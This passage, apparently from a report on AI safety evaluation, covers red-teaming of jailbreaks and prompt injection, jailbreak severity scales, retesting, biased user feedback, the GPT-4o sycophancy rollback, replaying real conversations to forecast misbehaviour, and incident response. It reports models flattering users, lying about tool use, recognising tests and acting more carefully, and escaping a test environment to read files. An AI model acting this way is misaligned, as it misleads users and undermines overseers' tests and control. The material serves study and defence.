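Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, that generates prompts, runs multi-step attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using it to replace people, who have to decide which risks matter and recognise harms that nobody has defined yet. They also found that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as mathematical methods, which need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model.

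Red teamers read a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support and procedures that let testers step away when they need to.

### How long to test

The time it takes to break a safeguard varies widely, even within one model. The head of UK AISI's red team says in *State of Jailbreaks* that it took something like five hours to get one model to answer a narrow set of biological misuse requests, which companies had invested in protecting against. Other kinds of harmful request took about ten minutes. An exercise that gave every topic an hour would have found the model unsafe on most other subjects but wrongly found it safe on biology.

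The length of a red-team exercise should depend on the attacker in the threat model. An hour may be enough to imitate a bored teenager, but it reveals little about what a criminal group could do in months. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to find a reusable jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far less time than such a group could spend.

Long exercises also let testers learn. Anthropic says outside teams find more complex weaknesses when they work with a system over a sustained period than in a single evaluation. UK AISI and OpenAI worked together from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. By the end, finding a reusable attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alerts, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. The number of alerts an attack triggers is worth recording, because an attack that works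 only after hundreds of alerts is much less useful to a criminal than one that works without any.

### Recording, reproducing and grading findings

Testers should record each finding in enough detail for someone who was not there to repeat it. That includes the exact version of the system, its settings and tools, the full conversation, the testers' level of access and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is easy to leave out. If an email makes the shop's agent send out records in one of every 20 attempts, an engineer who tries it once will probably see nothing and may close the report.

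Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a well-designed test for gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the images by hand. A single picture of a male boss would not have proved bias, but 50 pictures can show a pattern.

Grading is harder, partly because a frightening request can get a useless answer. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the request and the answer separately, then using both scores to judge how serious the finding is.

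In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has four parts:

- capability gain, also called uplift, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, meaning how many different attacks it helps with
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could learn of it

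The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A finding that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

The scale therefore gives the same jailbreak different grades at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A grade could also rise if a jailbreak's breadth grows, for example because a new version of the model can do more with it. Old grades need rechecking when the model or the available tools change.

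In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own framework, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares to the scoring system that security engineers use for software flaws. A shared scale would help because developers and outsiders often disagree about how severe a finding is. SecurityWeek reported that when someone claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its June 2026 launch, the company disputed the claim. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, has had similar trouble. Its head, Gleave, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen but contest severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not guarantee any action. A common scale would make disputes over severity easier to settle, but it would not change how deadlines are set.

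### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

After fixing a weakness, a developer needs a way to notice if it comes back. Anthropic's 2024 account describes turning experts' findings into tests. Experts first describe a threat and probe the model freely, then settle on a more standard method as they learn what works. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of test variations, which the developer can run automatically on each new version of the model.

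For Scenario B, the shop could begin with the one email that worked and vary its wording, language and hiding place. It should keep some variations from the engineers writing the fix, because they may otherwise produce a filter that recognises little beyond the test emails. The test set should also contain ordinary complaints, to check that the fix doesn't block real customers. Cases from incidents can go into the same set.

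Retesting a fix takes more attempts than people tend to expect. Suppose an attack worked in 10% of attempts before the fix. If the fix did nothing, ten further attempts would still all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Testers would need 29 failed attempts in a row to bring the chance of being misled below 5%.

Microsoft repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times on its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this because a repair can introduce new risks. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Both are necessary, since old attacks show whether old weaknesses have returned and new attacks may reveal weaknesses that the repair introduced.

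Outsiders should retest too, ideally on the version customers will receive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made several updates after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the updates worked. They may have been effective, though the outside evidence applies only to the version that failed.

### What the results can show

One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness existed in the version tested, under the test conditions. GAO's few tests showed that the safeguards of four major products could fail, but GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to tell which product was safest.

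Failing to find a weakness proves much less than finding one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes a program that combines known kinds of jailbreak, which it used to run several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The program looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. FAR.AI says this does not certify that the models are safe. The program used a limited set of attacks, and on some models a skilled person could find about ten times as many.

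A test that finds no failures supports only a limited claim about safety. Suppose testers send the shop's agent 300 emails with hidden instructions and it obeys none of them. If the thief's emails were just like the testers', the shop could be 95% confident that the agent would obey fewer than about one in 100. A thief who sent 1,000 emails might still succeed several times. The calculation also understates the risk, because the thief can change the wording after each failure.

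Success rates from red teaming are also easy to misread. In the 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 3.2% of chats but in 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts submitted for judging. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to be hijacked in normal use, because every participant was trying to hijack it. The organisers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair, so the figures may not apply to products that use it.

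These rates are most useful for comparing systems on the same test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Very few ordinary users send jailbreaks, so the share of everyday conversations that go wrong this way should be far below 8.5%, but a determined attacker can keep using whichever attacks work. Developers have to estimate failure rates in ordinary use from usage data.

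Red teaming also relies on a model behaving during a test as it would in real use. A capable model may notice signs of a test, such as invented names, an inbox with only three messages or a temptation that is too convenient, and behave more carefully than usual. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes this as increasingly common. It makes clean results less reliable, especially in tests of what a model does without any attacker, such as whether the shop's agent deletes accounts that staff told it to leave alone. The evidence from a successful attack is just as strong, since the model failed anyway.

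Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using a realistic copy of the system, with realistic data and jobs of realistic length. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report how often these occur. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and neither method can rule this out. For the most serious scenarios, it seems unwise to rely on a test that finds no problems without also limiting the agent's permissions.

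### The "security theater" charge

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) used public reports and news stories to study six exercises, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found that the companies disclosed only part of their methods. They accepted that red teaming could be valuable, but objected to presenting it as an answer to every risk when its purposes were often vague and practice varied widely. They described this as security theater, a term critics use for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

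Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism and answer part of it by describing how Microsoft's team works and what some of its operations found. They argue that nobody can make an AI system completely secure and that the aim should be to make attacks cost more than they are worth. By that standard, the evidence since 2024 is fairly encouraging. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. Developers can evidently make attacks much harder, although these figures don't show how much of the difference came from red teaming and how much from other safety work.

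The work with CAISI and UK AISI is a stronger reply because it links specific findings to specific fixes. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to restructure its safeguards. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the accounts of this work themselves and chose which examples to include. GAO's investigators, who had no such relationship with the companies, got past the safeguards on all four products the following year.

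The charge seems wrong about red teaming in general but right about some claims made for it. Readers can judge almost nothing from an announcement that a model went through thousands of hours of red teaming. Anthropic set a better example in a 2026 report on its Mythos 5.1 model, when it disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic graded the event as low severity, and readers can dispute that grade only because the company published the finding.

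## Using customer feedback and usage data

Developers need evidence from real use to learn how often ordinary customers will encounter the failures that red teaming finds. Some of this evidence is feedback that people choose to send, and the rest comes from records of what people typed and how the system answered.

### The channels

| Channel | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
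| Ratings, such as a thumbs up or down on an answer | Sudden changes in how much people like the answers | Wrong answers that please people |
| Support tickets and bug reports | Specific failures, often with an example that engineers can repeat | Failures that customers don't notice |
| Business customers' complaints | Conflicts with a customer's legal duties or security rules | Small customers, and the people whom the business itself serves |
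| Opt-in early testers | First reactions to a new version | People who would never volunteer |
| A/B tests | Which of two versions people prefer or use more | Slow harms, and anything that nobody measures |
| Automated analysis of conversations | Common uses, and abuse spread over many accounts | Rare cases, and what people do after the chat |
| Abuse investigations | How the most serious offenders work | Offenders who look like everyone else |

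In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment allows a fair comparison, which none of the other channels can provide.

Ratings are easy to collect but sparse. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of how to gauge satisfaction, examines a chat tool for software developers in which users rated about 200 of the AI's answers, or 0.6%. The researchers also used software to score the mood of each message that followed an answer, which covers far more of the conversations. This method would pick up a user who types "this doesn't work" but miss one who is happy with a wrong answer.

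Abuse investigators look for people trying to stay hidden. Anthropic compares activity on suspicious accounts with typical use, checks its own records against outside reports of attacks, and watches hacker forums and social media. Its staff can pass their findings to the teams that train the model or build its filters.

Business customers can change the design of a safeguard. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping conversation data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many sessions and accounts. Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the solution, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and sends automated warnings to their own staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. This deals with the privacy objection, but Anthropic will probably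 learn less about misuse inside these companies unless they choose to report it. More than 100 customers helped with the design, though Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers.

### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Staff cannot read millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in these conversations with much less human reading. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a language model first notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model gives each group a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. It discards groups that come from too few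 accounts, then removes any summary that still contains private information.

The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic switches off some of these protections for safety work. The results then include small groups, and a few authorised staff can trace them back to accounts. In one case Clio found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on Clio's results alone, because a group can include innocent users.

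Clio can also measure how well existing filters work, and threat models usually lack such figures. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups where the score and the filters disagreed. The filters wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed sexually explicit text when the request was to translate it. In one group of conversations, about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the filters flagged only 31%.

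Tamkin and colleagues note that the tool finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. They add that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent, and that its data don't cover what people did after they closed the chat.

### Sorting reports and updating the threat model

Suppose an appliance shop receives 14 complaints about its AI support agent in a week. Eleven are about refunds, two call the agent useless, and one is from a woman who received an email containing a stranger's address.

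Whoever reads customer reports should first look for harm that is still going on. The report about a stranger's address goes straight to the person who handles incidents, even though only one customer mentioned it. Next, the reader adds the facts an engineer will need, such as the date, the version of the agent and the full exchange, and merges reports that share a cause. Of the eleven refund complaints, nine quote the old return period and two concern a late courier, which has nothing to do with the agent. Merging by cause matters because customers describe the same fault in different ways and may use similar words for unrelated problems.

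The merged reports then go to a named person who maintains the threat model. The nine refund cases are evidence for Scenario A, in which the agent states outdated terms. If the agent answered 3,000 refund questions that week, the rate is at least nine in 3,000, and probably higher, since some customers won't have noticed. The complaint about the stranger's address matches no scenario, because Scenario B involves a thief and here the agent seems to have mixed up two accounts by itself. The threat model needs a new entry, and if nobody has the job of writing it, the shop will treat the complaint as closed once it has apologised.

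Merging customer reports is much harder when several faults overlap. In August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The cause was three separate bugs, one of which sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. That bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The company's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not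 reported. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to recent changes.

User reports helped Anthropic investigate a decline in the quality of Claude Code, its coding agent, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes between 4 March and 16 April. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told the model to keep its answers short. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general decline. Internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, but users sent reports through the product and posted examples that engineers could reproduce. LeadDev reported that one user, Laurenzo, supported her complaint with an analysis of 6,852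 session files.

Both cases suggest that developers should keep a dated list of every change and compare it with complaints sorted by version and platform. Releasing each change to a few users at a time also helps, because a rise in complaints from one group then points to the change that group received. After the 2026 case, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts.

### Who gives feedback, and what they reward

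People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave a rating than people with ordinary ones, as *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) notes of online reviews in general. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 conversations go well. If 1% of satisfied users leave a rating and 10% of dissatisfied users do, the developer receives 90 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the conversations went well.

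If the developer knows how often each group leaves ratings, it can correct the distortion by dividing each group's number of ratings by that rate (90 / 0.01 = 9,000 and 100 / 0.10 = 1,000), but it usually doesn't know the rates. In the simulations in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), a plain average of ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior information about how users leave ratings. Asking a random sample of users is simpler, provided enough of them reply.

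A random sample of current users leaves out anyone who has given up on the product. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied, but a survey of active users gives 68% because unhappy users are less likely to come back.

**Pleasing answers.** People may rate an answer highly because it flatters them, and collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them too much. Participants read an AI's answer about an invented dispute in one experiment and discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in the other. Those who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality, trusted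 the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

However, more flattery does not always win higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how accurate it stayed when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. Different people then discussed policy questions with these versions or used them to improve their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the most sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one. Their tasks had few clear right answers, so many of them may never have seen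 the model give up a correct answer. Still, a developer relying on satisfaction scores could not have told the ordinary version from the most sycophantic one, and would have had a reason to reject the most accurate version.

Customer feedback misses victims who never complain, a problem that medicine has studied for much longer. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of drugs, but *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Canadian researchers counted 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. Doctors see these reactions in hospital, whereas a person who loses money after an AI gives a stranger convincing advice on committing fraud may not know that AI was involved,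 and has no way to rate the AI's response.

The number of reports can also change while the number of harms stays the same. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports in the European drug database rose after the law changed, and that the increase seems to come mainly from members of the public reporting non-serious reactions. An AI developer that makes its complaint button easier to find should expect the same effect.

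People who already know the technology are more likely to give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, found that they may appeal more to frequent users and people with some knowledge of AI. It also found that the interface encourages individual feedback and discourages groups from giving feedback together. Developers should therefore count affected people separately from messages and check which languages, countries and types of customer are missing from the feedback.

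### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model far too eager to please. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds much that the company left out.

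The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several such signals score them for things like correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update also contained changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

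OpenAI then put the new model through its usual review. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions without real users, and in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some who tested HH reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too keen to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss it. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour already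 discouraged it. The testers therefore had no sycophancy score to set against HH's good results on other measures. Managers chose the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The A/B results deserved less weight than they got. The new reward signal trained the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test measured that same approval, so the model's success was not independent evidence that it was good for users. The testers applied a different standard, which made their doubts more valuable as evidence.

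OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that it was praising them excessively. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which is more dangerous than flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

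The rollback only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of these cases came from the April update, and nobody can say how many a better review would have prevented. When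 OpenAI did look for signs of distress, after releasing GPT-5 that August, it estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It could have made a similar estimate from usage data earlier.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good
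- to add a sycophancy test to the release process, and improve its other offline and A/B tests
- to give more weight to hands-on testing
- to offer some new versions to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase
- to check more carefully whether models follow its published guidelines on behaviour
- to announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch is the most important, because it applies to problems for which no test exists yet. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The alpha phase seems weaker, since volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may enjoy the behaviour the phase is meant to catch. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

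That August, users had also complained in the opposite direction because GPT-5 was less flattering, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o and brought it back after the protests. When it announced the model's final retirement the following January, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), so the share was higher among users who could choose it. The loudest users were right about the danger in April, but many of them wanted the warmth back in August, so OpenAI could not have settled either question by counting complaints.

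### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A test for sycophancy will catch sycophancy, but the next surprise may be something else. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that starts from real conversations instead of a list of known problems. It is called Deployment Simulation, and it is a replay test, meaning that it runs a new model on past conversations to see how it would have answered. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

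1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off just after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the method for detecting each, and count how often each occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
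5. If the company releases the model, apply the same detection method to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The fifth step makes this unusual among safety tests, because it lets the developer find out how wrong it was.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. For the three older models, the researchers already had the results when they did their analysis. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore not made entirely before release.

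The researchers compared the replay test with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay test got the direction of change right in 12 of them, and the chosen prompts in seven. Three of the chosen prompts' six misses were in extremist content, where those prompts had drawn no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a random sample of real conversations is better at showing whether a common problem is growing or shrinking.

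The replay test was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with a simple forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been under GPT-5.2. The replay test was closer in 11 of 20 categories but showed no overall gain. Many rates had barely moved, so a forecast of no change was often accurate. Among the 11 categories that changed a lot, the replay test was closer in eight. A developer can't use that result directly, though, because it learns which categories changed a lot only after release.

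| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Cases per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one answer from the model.*

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched the web. The method predicted a steep fall to 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in the software that ran the model. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and they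 have since fixed what they think was the main cause. The method did better with GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. The researchers found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release.

The row on emotional reliance deserves as much attention, because it is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. The method forecast a slight fall, but the rate rose about two and a half times. One possible reason is that the method replaces only a single answer and takes the earlier part of the conversation from the old model, so it can't capture the new model drawing a user in over many messages. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

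Replaying real conversations helps developers test models that recognise tests. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. If the invented shop replayed last month's emails with a new model, it would not want the model to issue the refunds again. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 of their coworkers' sessions with a coding agent. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

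The sample also excluded business customers, people who use the model through their own software, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data. Old conversations don't show how people will use a new feature. Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public chats. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

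### What a result of zero failures means

Suppose a developer replays N conversations and finds no case of some failure. If its true rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in N trials is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After N clean trials, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

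For N = 100,000, the limit is 3 in 100,000, so a product that gives 50 million answers a day could still produce up to 1,500 failures a day. If one failure had turned up in the 100,000, the limit would be about 4.7 in 100,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are representative of real use and independent of one another. For example, 100,000 answers from 2,000 heavy users contain less information than 100,000 answers from as many people. The rule also assumes that the developer recognises every failure it sees. If the detection method misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N.

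Ruling out a kind of failure that nobody has named takes more data. For new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of roughly 0.4 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues used a limit of 2.9 in 100,000, about seven times higher, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new pattern only once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new patterns at once.

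OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing to use red teaming and targeted tests for rarer ones. Ruling out a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would take about 30 million replays in which it never appears. Even that might miss the most severe harms, because the person who intends to cause one may not have started using the product yet.

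## Responding to an incident and learning from it

When a failure that no test revealed finally happens, staff can easily destroy the evidence, misread it or fail to share it.

### The steps of a response

A full response to an incident involves nine tasks:

1. Detect the event.
2. Judge how severe it is and how severe it could become.
3. Contain it, so that the harm stops growing.
4. Preserve the evidence.
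5. Find the causes.
6. Fix them.
7. Write up what happened for people who weren't involved.
8. Turn the failure into a test.
9. Check whether the same cause exists elsewhere.

The order is approximate. Staff often have to contain an incident before they know how severe it is, and they should preserve evidence while containing it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, journalists, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's products. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the harm and investigate the incident's root cause, scope and impact, and staff check whether the law requires a report to the authorities.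 Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and finish outstanding work.

Making the retrospective optional seems a mistake, because much of the learning happens there. A safer rule would require one for every incident above a set severity. The summary also leaves out preserving evidence, writing new tests and looking for the same cause elsewhere, though OpenAI did all of these after the incidents described below. Cybersecurity incidents have a separate plan, and an AI agent that breaks into a computer could fall under either plan. After such a case in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident.

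In the example of the invented shop, a customer received a stranger's address, and the shop knows of only that one misdirected email. The harm is small if the cause was a one-off glitch, but hundreds of people may be affected if the agent confuses accounts whenever two customers share a surname. The shop should grade the incident by the worst explanation that the facts still allow, and lower the grade as it rules explanations out. If it grades the incident only by what it already knows, nobody will look for other misdirected emails.

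To contain the problem, the shop could stop the agent from looking up accounts and have staff answer emails that require a lookup. Before changing anything else, the shop should copy the customer's message, the exact text the model received, the account notes, the agent's settings and the log of its actions, and store the copies where the agent can't alter them. Correcting the account note first might solve the customer's problem but erase the only record of what misled the agent.

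Investigators rarely find a single root cause. They can ask why the failure happened, what led to each cause, and why each safeguard didn't stop it. The agent opened the wrong account because two customers had the same surname, and it could do so because its login covers every account. Nobody noticed because staff read only complaints. Each answer suggests a different fix. Matching customers by email address would prevent the surname mix-up. Limiting the agent to the sender's own account would prevent it too, and would also block the theft of records in Scenario B.

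The write-up should record what people knew at each point, which safeguards worked, and who will make each fix and by when. The shop can then turn the failure into a set of varied tests, as red teams do with successful attacks. Finally, it should check its other systems. If the shop's telephone assistant uses the same login, it has the same weakness, even if no caller has complained.

### Why near misses count

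Suppose the shop's agent tries to delete live accounts ten times in a year, and the database refuses nine times. If the shop records only losses, it will learn about the problem from the one attempt that succeeds, probably months later than if it had recorded every attempt. Recording every attempt would also show how much the shop depends on the database's refusals and whether the agent is trying more often, so the shop could see the risk rising even while losses stay at zero.

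The lesson from a near miss depends on why it did no harm. If a safeguard designed for that failure stopped it, the event is evidence that the safeguard works. If luck prevented the harm, as when an agent happens to delete a spare copy of the database, the event is evidence of a gap. The developer should treat it almost as seriously as a real loss, because no safeguard would have prevented one.

People tend to grade near misses by their results, which makes nearly all of them look trivial. Staff can avoid this by giving each near miss two grades, one for what happened and one for what could easily have happened. The second grade should determine how thoroughly they investigate. A company that runs many agents may record thousands of blocked actions a day, so it will have to group them by cause and concentrate on new patterns and cases with a high second grade.

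### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. The model then did things that OpenAI's release tests had not revealed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

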